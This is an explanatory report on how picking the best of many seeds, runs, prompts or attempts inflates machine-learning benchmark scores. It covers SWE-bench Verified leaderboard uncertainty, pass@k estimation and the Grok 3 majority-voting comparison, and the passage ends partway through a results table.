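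More seeds would help, but each one requires another training run. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 small test problems, about 334,000 times for each pairing, to establish how well each really performed. They then checked how often confidence intervals from smaller samples were right. With every problem weighted equally, they needed about 100 seeds per pairing before they could trust the intervals. Highly cited papers had used one, three or five. Because such small numbers are normal, a paper that reports three runs attracts no suspicion, and its readers can't tell whether the researcher ran three or thirty.

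### Fine-tuning one language model 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how well BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could perform when fine-tuned with a very large number of seeds. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. The seeds controlled only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. On three tasks, the researchers tried every combination of 25 data orders and 25 sets of starting values, and on a fourth they tried 15 of each.

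| Task | Runs | Spread of the runs | Two earlier published results | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 625 | 6.1 | 88.0 and 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 625 | 6.9 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 |
| Judging grammar | 625 | 10.1 | 60.6 and 62.1 | 67.6 |
| Judging sentiment | 225 | 0.3 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 |

On the second task, the best run beat the earlier results for the same model by about 7 points. On the paraphrase task, it even scored higher than three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One of the two earlier papers had already reported the best of 20 or 100 runs, as *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) notes, so the gain over an ordinary run was probably larger.

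For the sentiment task, where the scores nearly follow a bell curve, the earlier formula implies that the best of 225 runs should beat the average run by about 0.8 points. That is less than half of the 1.9-point lead over the better earlier result, so something besides the seed probably contributed, such as how often the researchers checked each model during training. On the other three tasks, some runs failed to learn and did little better than always giving the most common answer. Those failures lower the average and widen the spread, and reporting only the best run hides them.

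Dodge and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best run and to score it. The second task had only 277 questions, so a 7-point gain is about 19 questions, and some of it may be luck. But one set of starting values came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. That is hard to explain by chance, so some seeds apparently did produce better models.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for image recognition. It reports pairs of seeds whose accuracy differed by more than 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. It then split the test pictures in two and found that seeds that did well on one half had almost no advantage on the other, so the differences came from the limited number of test pictures and not from the quality of the models. The two findings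 are compatible because a seed can matter a great deal when training sometimes fails, but hardly at all when every run trains successfully.

### The expected best result for a given number of trials

The best score from 625 runs is hard to compare with the score from a single run. In a 2019 paper, Card and colleagues proposed publishing the expected best result for every number of trials up to the number run. A trial may use a new seed, new training settings or both, provided the researcher draws them at random.

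Suppose a researcher has $B$ results, and $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$th lowest. The expected best of $n$ trials is the average of the highest score over every possible group of $n$ results:

$$\hat E[\text{best of } n]=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,x_{(j)}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which $x_{(j)}$ is the highest score. Suppose a volatile method scores 60, 64, 68, 72 and 76. These scores form ten pairs. The higher score is 76 in four pairs, 72 in three, 68 in two and 64 in one, so the expected best of two is 72. A steady method scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74.

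| Trials | Steady method, expected best | Volatile method, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

If one developer tries the volatile method five times and another tries the steady method twice, the best score will be about 76 for the volatile method and 73 for the steady one. With the full table, a reader can compare the methods at the same number of trials. The steady method scores higher when each gets two trials, and the volatile method scores higher when each gets five, so the better choice depends on how many runs the user can do.

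Card and colleagues found such a reversal when they tried two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences, with 50 trials each. A simple statistical model had the higher expected best result with up to about ten trials, and a neural network did better with more. But each trial took 1.6 seconds for the simple model and 39 seconds for the network. Plotting the results against computing time would account for this difference, but not for what researchers have learned over years about which settings are worth trying for a familiar model.

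Even without the full results, a reader who knows how many trials each method had can better interpret a win. A method that wins with fewer trials would probably still win with more, but if the method with more trials wins, the extra trials may be the reason. Readers seldom had this information. Of 50 language-processing papers that Card and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference, 10% gave the number of trials.

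The formula above is a correction by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The original version draws results with replacement, so the same run can appear twice in a group while a better one is missing. Tang and colleagues proved that this makes the estimate too low on average. For the volatile method, the original version gives 74.3 at five trials instead of 76. In one of their simulations, the error was large enough to rank the wrong model first. They also found that the usual 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 50 results, contained the true expected best of 20 only about 70% of the time. Such a curve is therefore less reliable at its right-hand end than at its left.

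Publishing the curve shows the effect of extra trials, but methods with more varied results are still rewarded. To compare methods on a typical run, readers can use the first row, which is the plain average.

### Seeds in tests of reasoning models

Recent studies of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, mostly vary the sampling seed instead of the training seed. The sampling seed controls the random choice of tokens when a trained model answers test questions, and changing it takes far less compute than retraining. Coding agents vary between runs in a similar way.

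Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models with 20 evaluation seeds each. One test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. They reported a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure probably describes a range of scores, because 30 independent problems cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. When they later tested more models, most had standard deviations of 3 to 8 points on AIME 2024.

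Even the smaller figures are large enough for picking the best run to raise a score substantially. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten runs would average about 36%. That is nearly as high as the 37.0% average of DeepScaleR, the strongest of nine models that other developers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning.

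Several of the nine had much smaller gains than their developers had reported. The reported gains for the Open-RS models, for example, were 10 to 15 points on various tests, but the models averaged only 0.2 to 2.6 points above the original on AIME 2024, which was not significant. This doesn't prove that anyone picked a lucky seed, because developers had used different software and settings, and a change of hardware alone moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

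Averaging several attempts per problem reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives scores for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, under three evaluation seeds. Each score averages eight attempts at every problem in a mathematics competition.

| Evaluation seed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
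|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.8 | 35.4 | 35.0 | 21.7 | 34.0 |
| 1024 | 47.5 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 35.1 |
| 65536 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 35.3 |
| Best for each test | 47.5 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 37.1 |

The seed with the highest scores on two of the tests had the lowest on HMMT 2025, as one would expect if the differences are due to luck. A developer who picked one seed for all four tests could report an average of 35.3. Picking a seed separately for each test would raise the average to 37.1 without any change to the model.

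*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points between evaluation seeds on AIME 2024, even with 32 attempts per problem, and treats gaps of a point or less as noise. Retraining its method three times changed the score by only about 0.3 points, though three runs give a rough estimate at best. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model, warns that even two sets of five runs can differ on AIME 2025, and attributes some of the disagreements between published scores to this variation.

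### Choosing the best prompt

Developers can also choose how instructions are worded. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studies embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction with each text. The MTEB benchmark tests them with one instruction per task, which developers can supply themselves.

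The study tried about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 datasets with six models. Most models' published scores were above the median for these prompts, but some were well below it, so developers had not always found a good prompt. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt for each task and the other models kept their defaults. Any of the six could reach first place if its rivals used their worst prompts, but one person would have to control every model's prompt, as the writer of a comparison might.

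Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that the selection need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. High published scores may also have an innocent cause, because a model should do well with the kind of instruction it saw in training.

A customer can copy a good prompt, but not a lucky evaluation seed. Trying a few prompts gained up to 10 points in this study, at almost no cost. It is unfair, however, to compare a model that has had 40 trials with one that has had a single trial, which is again the problem of unequal budgets.

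### What happened when an automated search retested its winners

Automated search can make hundreds of such choices without a person looking at any of them. In *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the system keeps the programs that train the best agents. Each search screens about 230 programs, giving each a short training run with one seed. About 18 go on to a longer test with two seeds, and five go on to full training with three seeds. The system then selects the program with the highest final score.

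Li and colleagues then retrained the winners on nine tasks. On seven, the new score was lower than the winning score, by between 0.001 and 0.071 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. On the other two it was higher. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven falls in nine would happen about 9% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence of the winner's curse. The drop might have been larger with new seeds, since both rounds appear to have used mostly the same three seeds. The researchers published the new scores and explained that the selection scores were biased upwards.

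Their results also show that using only three seeds can make a method look better or worse than it is. On a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, one winning program earned rewards of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Its average of about 965 is 141 times that of the original algorithm, but two of the three runs failed. On another task, where −200 means complete failure, a winner scored −178.6 with three seeds and −144.9 with ten. It solved the task in eight of the ten runs, but the first three seeds happened to include two failures.

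### When keeping the best seed is legitimate

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as another setting that developers may tune, and counts choosing the best seed on validation data as a safe use. Developers set aside validation data for making such choices, then test the chosen model on different examples.

Choosing the best run has practical value if some runs really are better. For BERT, Dodge and colleagues recommend starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early. On the paraphrase task, with enough computing power for 20 full runs, the best plan they found was to start 41 and continue only the top 11 after 30% of training. If a developer releases a model from one of those 11 runs, customers don't have to use a model from a failed run.

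Suppose a method's training runs average 80 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point in true quality, and the validation questions add noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer trains 20 models and keeps the one with the highest validation score. To report that model's score honestly, the developer must retest it on fresh data and give customers the same model.

| What the developer measures | Expected score |
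|---|---|
| An average run | 80.0 |
| The selected model, on the validation data | 82.6 |
| The selected model, on fresh data of the same kind | 81.3 |
| A new run of the same method, with a new seed | 80.0 |

As with the private variants on Arena, retesting removes only the part of the gain that came from luck, which here is half. Each set of fresh data works only once, because a developer who retests five finalists and ships the highest scorer is again selecting partly for luck.

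The 81.3 does not show that the training method is better. Suppose a rival method also averages 80, and its developer trains it once. The first method would lead by 1.3 points even on fresh data, although the two methods are equal. Adding thousands of test questions would measure the selected model more precisely, but that model would still come from only one of 20 training runs. Anyone who applied the method to their own data would get an ordinary run, unless they also trained 20 models and kept the best.

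A developer can reasonably define its method as training 20 models and keeping the best. The fair comparison is then with the best of 20 models trained using a rival method, chosen and retested in the same way.

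## SWE-bench Verified and small leads from single runs

Developers of coding agents can get several scores to choose from without retraining, because each rerun of the finished agent on a benchmark produces a new score. SWE-bench Verified is the most widely used benchmark for such agents. Entries on its official leaderboard are often less than a percentage point apart, and most of the scores come from a single run.

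### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and a real problem report posted by a user or programmer, and it writes a patch, a set of code changes meant to fix the problem. Scoring software applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe most of the work as simple bug fixes in familiar code.

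The tasks come from a larger set of 2,294, some of which were nearly impossible. OpenAI gives the example of a test that required a warning with exact wording, which the problem report never mentioned. It therefore had professional software developers screen the tasks, and released the Verified set in August 2024. A patch that passes the tests can still be wrong, however, as Martinez and Franch (2026) warn in *What's in a Benchmark?*

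Developers add an entry by opening a pull request, a public proposal to add files to the benchmark's repository. Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries by September 2025, 74 of them from companies. According to SWE-bench's submission page, developers can run the scoring software on their own machines, so they can see a run's score before deciding whether to submit it.

### Ten runs of the same agent

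Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much the score from a single run can vary. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores for a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

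The open model Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one scaffold at its recommended temperature, and from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. The spread was larger at temperature zero for four of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and the same to one decimal place for the other two.

On one task at temperature zero, two runs of this model produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

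The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run in the scaffold used to train it. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it therefore gets mixed results on 37.4% of tasks, or 187 tasks. The standard deviation of its total score between runs was only 1.5 points, or seven to eight tasks, because good luck on some tasks mostly cancels bad luck on others.

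### Choosing one run out of several

Suppose a developer runs an agent with that spread five times and submits only the highest-scoring run. By the earlier formula, the expected gain is $1.16\times1.5=1.7$ points, or about nine tasks. DeepSWE-preview's score would rise from 34.4% to about 36.1%. This is far below its pass@5, because tasks that the submitted run fails still count as failures even if another run solved them.

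The entry would look like any other single run, but its score would be the highest of five. The table gives the expected gain in percentage points for several spreads that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The formula assumes that run scores follow a bell curve, and the scores in 11 of their 12 configurations were consistent with one.

| Spread between runs | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
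|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (lowest measured) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 (median) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.8 (highest measured) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

These gains matter because new records on this benchmark beat the old ones by small margins. Xu and colleagues found that the top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. At the median spread, a developer could gain that much by running an agent twice and submitting the better result. The spread of the record-holding agents is unknown and may be smaller. Devstral-2, the strongest model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, averaged 63.5% in one scaffold at its recommended temperature, with a spread of 1.1 points. With that spread, three runs would be enough to gain 0.8 points.

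A developer can also keep rerunning its agent until it beats the top score. An agent that averages 1 point below the top score, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, will beat it in about a quarter of runs. Over five runs, the agent has a 77% chance of beating it at least once.

As with the choice of prompts, this selection may be unintentional. For instance, a developer might rerun the benchmark after each change to the agent and keep the highest-scoring version. A rule allowing only one attempt per task would not prevent this, since each run could still make just one attempt at each task.

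Some agents legitimately make several attempts. According to SWE-bench, the official table includes systems that generate several candidate patches and review them before submitting one. These systems must choose a patch without seeing the benchmark's tests, so customers can use the same procedure, though they cannot reproduce a lucky benchmark run.

Neither Bjarnason and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report finding a developer who selected runs, and public records don't reliably show how often it happens. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five combinations of model and scaffold that developers submitted more than once. Scores for the same combination differed by 13 to 116 tasks, but developers may have improved their scaffolds between submissions. Liu and colleagues recommend that each entry include the number of attempts in machine-readable form.

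### How many runs a small lead requires

Publishing the average of several runs would remove the gain from picking one, but a reliable comparison of close rivals takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs of each agent, $\sigma$ is the spread between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the agents. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80.

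With a spread of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Detecting the median record-setting gain of 0.8 points would take 56 runs of each, or 112 in total. Bjarnason and colleagues' whole study used 120 runs and 25.6 billion tokens. Even 112 runs would only establish which agent is better on these 500 tasks.

### Estimating the leader's luck by resampling

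A different set of 500 tasks might have put another agent first. Xu and colleagues estimated how much this chance in task selection matters, using a February 2026 snapshot of the official leaderboard, which had 173 entries and two agents tied for first at 79.2%. They used a form of bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one.

They start with a grid of tasks (rows) and entries (columns), where 1 marks a solved task and 0 a failure. They then draw 268 rows at random, putting each row back each time, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each row keeps the results of all 173 entries together, which preserves the tendency of agents to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

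Next, they rank the entries on the drawn tasks and compare the winner's score there with the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. They repeat this 5,000 times, and do the same for second place, third place and so on. The estimated overstatement at rank $k$ is

$$\hat b_k=\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(s_k^{(b)}-f_k^{(b)}\right).$$

Here $N=500$, $m=268$ and $B=5{,}000$. In draw $b$, $s_k^{(b)}$ is the score of the entry that finishes $k$th, and $f_k^{(b)}$ is that entry's score on the full benchmark. The square root, about 0.73, adjusts for scores on 268 tasks being noisier than scores on 500.

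The average difference for first place is about 1.5 points before this scaling and 1.12 after it. Because the leaders are tied, each gets the average of the first- and second-place corrections, 0.90 points, so their adjusted score is 78.3%.

Xu and colleagues draw fewer than the full 500 tasks because the observed gaps between close entries are partly luck. A smaller draw adds more noise relative to those gaps, so entries of nearly equal quality change places more often, as they would on new tasks. The choice of 268 tasks is a convention. Draws of 12 to 144 tasks gave first-place corrections of 1.3 to 1.9 points, so the published figure is at the low end.

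### Rank intervals and tiers

The order is also uncertain. In the same 5,000 draws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, counting ties as fractions, and the third-placed entry came first 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval containing at least the middle 80% of its ranks. For both leaders, this interval runs from first to sixth.

They then group the entries into tiers, starting at the top and adding the next entry as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the corrections, rank probabilities, intervals and tiers with every leaderboard, in a report they call RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report).

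The number of entries in the leading tier depends heavily on the method. With 95% intervals instead of 80%, it grows from 13 to 24. If results on tasks from the same software project are assumed to be correlated, it shrinks to four, although 12 projects are too few to calculate this reliably. The first-place correction hardly changes under that assumption, at 1.16 points.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler test on the table as it stood on 30 July 2026. They compared neighbouring entries on the tasks that only one of the two solved. If two agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any such task. Neighbours in the top thirty typically differed on 61 tasks, so a significant lead would have to exceed $1.96\sqrt{61}\approx15$ tasks, or about 3 percentage points. The median lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed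 significantly.

The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other missed. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, leaving only 164 that could separate any of them. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to separate a typical pair of adjacent entries near the top of the leaderboard.

Larger differences in the table are more reliable. Among the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, though only 41 still did after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. A customer can therefore use the table to rule out weaker agents, but not to choose between the top few.

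### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues checked the correction with the same split-half test they used to measure the winner's curse. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average error in the winner's score on the half used for ranking from 1.96 points too high to 0.18. It worked less well for second and third place, where it subtracted too much and turned errors of 0.66 and 0.72 points into −0.72 and −0.52.

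In 100 simulated benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where each agent's true average was known, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in any one benchmark fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction therefore removes most of the bias, but a particular leader's adjusted score may still be wrong by a point or two.

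Seven of the 13 record-setting gains in 2025 were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.90 points. This is a reason to be cautious about small records, but it doesn't prove that seven of the new leaders were no better than the old ones. The 0.90 figure is for the leaders in the 2026 snapshot, and the overstatement may have been different when each record was set. The previous leader's score was probably too high as well, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

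### Withheld runs remain hidden

RULER corrects for luck in which tasks were sampled, using only developers' published results. Suppose two developers submit identical results for all 500 tasks, but one ran its agent once and the other picked the best of five runs. Both entries get the same correction, although the second developer's agent is probably worse.

The calculation also leaves out versions that developers tested and dropped, as well as changes they made after seeing their scores on these tasks, because every draw ranks the same 173 entries.

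An independent rerun would expose much of the gain from selecting a run. SWE-bench's maintainers do something similar in a separate comparison of language models, where they run every model themselves in the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so developers cannot choose which run to publish. Scores still depend partly on luck in the tasks, and Xu and colleagues put six of the comparison's 41 models in the leading tier.

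This comparison also leaves out the developers' own scaffolds, which can affect a score far more than a lucky run. Liu and colleagues found that entries using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The developers' skill and effort also differed, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole range.

### Scores outside the official table

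The top official score was still 79.2% in July 2026, but developers also publish results elsewhere. Steel, a company that keeps an unofficial list, gives 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the official leader may not be the best agent available.

Developers who publish their own scores have also chosen which tasks to count. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's later releases used all 500. Developers commonly leave out tasks that do not run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI itself omits 16 and expects this to make a negligible difference. The effect could be larger if an agent would have failed the omitted tasks. For example, an agent that solves 350 tasks scores 70.0% out of 500 but 73.4% out of 477.

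Developers may also have trained their models on data including the benchmark's public code and fixes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models saw only the problem report and had to name the file containing the bug. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. If memory of the projects explains part of that difference, averaging more runs will not remove the advantage it gives, because every run uses the same tasks.

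## pass@k in coding and reasoning tests

The SWE-bench Verified table counts one attempt per task, so an agent gets no credit for tasks it could have solved on a second try. Other coding and mathematics tests use pass@k, which gives credit if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. Developers publish pass@k scores, and some now train models to raise them.

### Estimating the score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave pass@k its usual form, building on a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. The 2021 paper used pass@k to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python functions from short descriptions. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems, each with an average of 7.7 unit tests (automatic checks of the function's output). Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

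The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make $k$ attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but a single set of $k$ attempts depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and averaged over every possible group of $k$. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

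$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If two of five attempts are correct, for example, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.7. This is the same formula as the expected best of several training runs, applied to results that can only be 0 or 1.

Putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.64 in this example, underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester makes two attempts. The proper estimate is 0 if both attempts fail and 1 otherwise, which averages 75%. Using the observed success rate gives 0, 0.75 or 1 for zero, one or two successes, which averages 62.5%.

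The proper estimate can still be noisy. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings become unstable when $k$ is close to the number of attempts per task. When the two are equal, every task scores either 0 or 1, so one lucky success can raise a task's score from 0 to 1.

### Counting unit tests as attempts

The formula works only if $n$ counts independent attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes implementations that use the number of unit tests instead. Suppose one agent submits a program that passes four of its ten tests, and another submits one that passes two of five. Both programs are wrong, and both pass 40% of their tests. But if $n$ is the number of tests and $c$ the number passed, the formula gives pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%.

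In simulated data with three agents, ten tasks and eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct method gave 0% to 12.5%. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the mistaken method in their own test software, so the simulation shows how large the error can be but not how common it is. They also ran a real agent once on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

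Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score "reliability@k", which is misleading because a task still counts as solved if any one of $k$ attempts succeeds. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each attempt at every task would have a reliability@5 of 92%. For a user who needs every attempt to work, pass^k is more useful.

### What pass@k rewards

Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores, as with the earlier pair of systems averaging 70%, and a model with a lower pass@1 can score higher at larger k. In this example, the specialist always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. On each attempt at any task, the generalist has a 50% chance of success and the weak generalist has a 20% chance.

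| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Generalist | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Weak generalist | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |

The weak generalist overtakes the specialist at four attempts, although its first attempt is right less than half as often. Real systems fall between these extremes. If DeepSWE-preview had an equal chance of solving every task in SWE-bench Verified, its 34.4% average would imply a pass@5 of 88%, but its measured pass@5 was 52.9%.

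Calculus shows where a developer gains most from an improvement. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a task, the task contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ to the score, and a small increase in $p$ raises that contribution at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same weight and interprets it as $k$ times the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail. Another success matters only then, because otherwise the task already counts as solved.

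| Current chance of success | Weight under pass@1 | Weight under pass@8 | Weight under pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 7.9 | 60 |
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Under pass@8, raising the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 2% adds about 7 points to a task's score. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds a third of a point, though most users would notice the second improvement far more. A small improvement raises pass@8 more than pass@1 on tasks that the model solves less than about 26% of the time. For pass@64, the threshold is about 6%.

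A developer can also raise pass@k by making the model's attempts more varied, which requires no retraining. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At the higher temperature, individual attempts were less reliable, but the model was more likely to produce at least one correct program in 100 attempts.

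### Three ways to use many attempts

A score from 64 attempts can be calculated in several ways. Under pass@64, the tester compares every attempt with the answer key and counts the task as solved if at least one is right. In self-selected best-of-n, the system chooses one attempt to submit without seeing the key. In majority voting, it submits the most common final answer.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared the first two methods using Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on complete functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. When they generated 100 attempts per problem and submitted the one with the highest average probability per token according to the model, it solved 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to select the attempt, it solved 77.5%. Selecting by probability therefore produced only about a sixth of the improvement that selecting with the tests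 did, and users of autocomplete tools usually have no tests.

Majority voting needs no answer key, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model makes 64 independent attempts at a question and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer must appear at least 33 times for majority voting to select it.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 64 is right | At least one of 64 is right |
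|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 95% | almost 100% |
| 40% | about 5% | almost 100% |

Voting makes a model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions where it usually makes the same mistake. If the wrong answers are scattered, a right answer that appears 40% of the time will normally win the vote. A pass@64 score doesn't show which of these cases a question falls into.

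### Grok 3 and ARC-AGI

In February 2025, xAI launched its Grok 3 models with scores from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains that the highest scores came from "cons@64", or majority voting over 64 attempts. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing these scores with the 86.6 that OpenAI's o3-mini-high had scored without voting.

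| Model | First attempt (pass@1) | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not in the comparison |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini-high only when they had 64 attempts and it did not. The smaller Grok model scores higher than the larger one on first attempts but lower after voting. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts, but Tech Edition (2025) notes that those mainly compared OpenAI's own models. A customer could reproduce xAI's higher scores by paying for 64 answers and taking the most common one, so the comparison was unfair only because the models had unequal numbers of attempts.

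ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, allows two attempts at each answer. The solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, then applies the same change to a new grid, and earns the point if either attempt is correct. Every entrant gets two attempts, so the rule avoids the problem with the Grok comparison, but it still rewards hedging. If a system's first choice has a 60% chance of being right and its second choice has a 25% chance, submitting both raises its chance of success from 60% to 85%. The rule also does not limit computation, because a system can generate hundreds of candidates privately and submit the two most common.

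More recent labels can show a different kind of selection. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* (2026), a footnote in xAI's August 2026 launch table for Grok 4.6 reads, "Third-party model scores are the best of self-reported or publicly available results". This rule favours xAI's rivals, which had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks. The footnote explains how xAI selected the scores, but readers also need to know how many attempts produced each score and who chose among them. One company's table can't show whether laboratories in general now give that information.

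### Training a model to maximise pass@k

Developers also build pass@k into training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The usual method rewards each attempt separately, so it optimises pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) instead rewards attempts according to the groups they belong to.

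Suppose the model is being trained to improve pass@2 and makes four attempts at a problem. In the basic version of the method, each correct attempt earns 0.5, and a wrong attempt earns 0.5 multiplied by the share of its possible partners that are correct. If only one attempt is correct, each wrong one earns about 0.17, so training favours the correct answer. If three are correct, the wrong one also earns 0.5, because every pair it could join contains a correct attempt. Training then stops correcting that mistake and shifts toward harder problems.

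Walder and Karkhanis of Google DeepMind tested the method on two open models. The figures are percentages on tasks the models had not seen in training, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Trained for pass@1: pass@1 | Trained for pass@1: pass@16 | Trained for pass@8: pass@1 | Trained for pass@8: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
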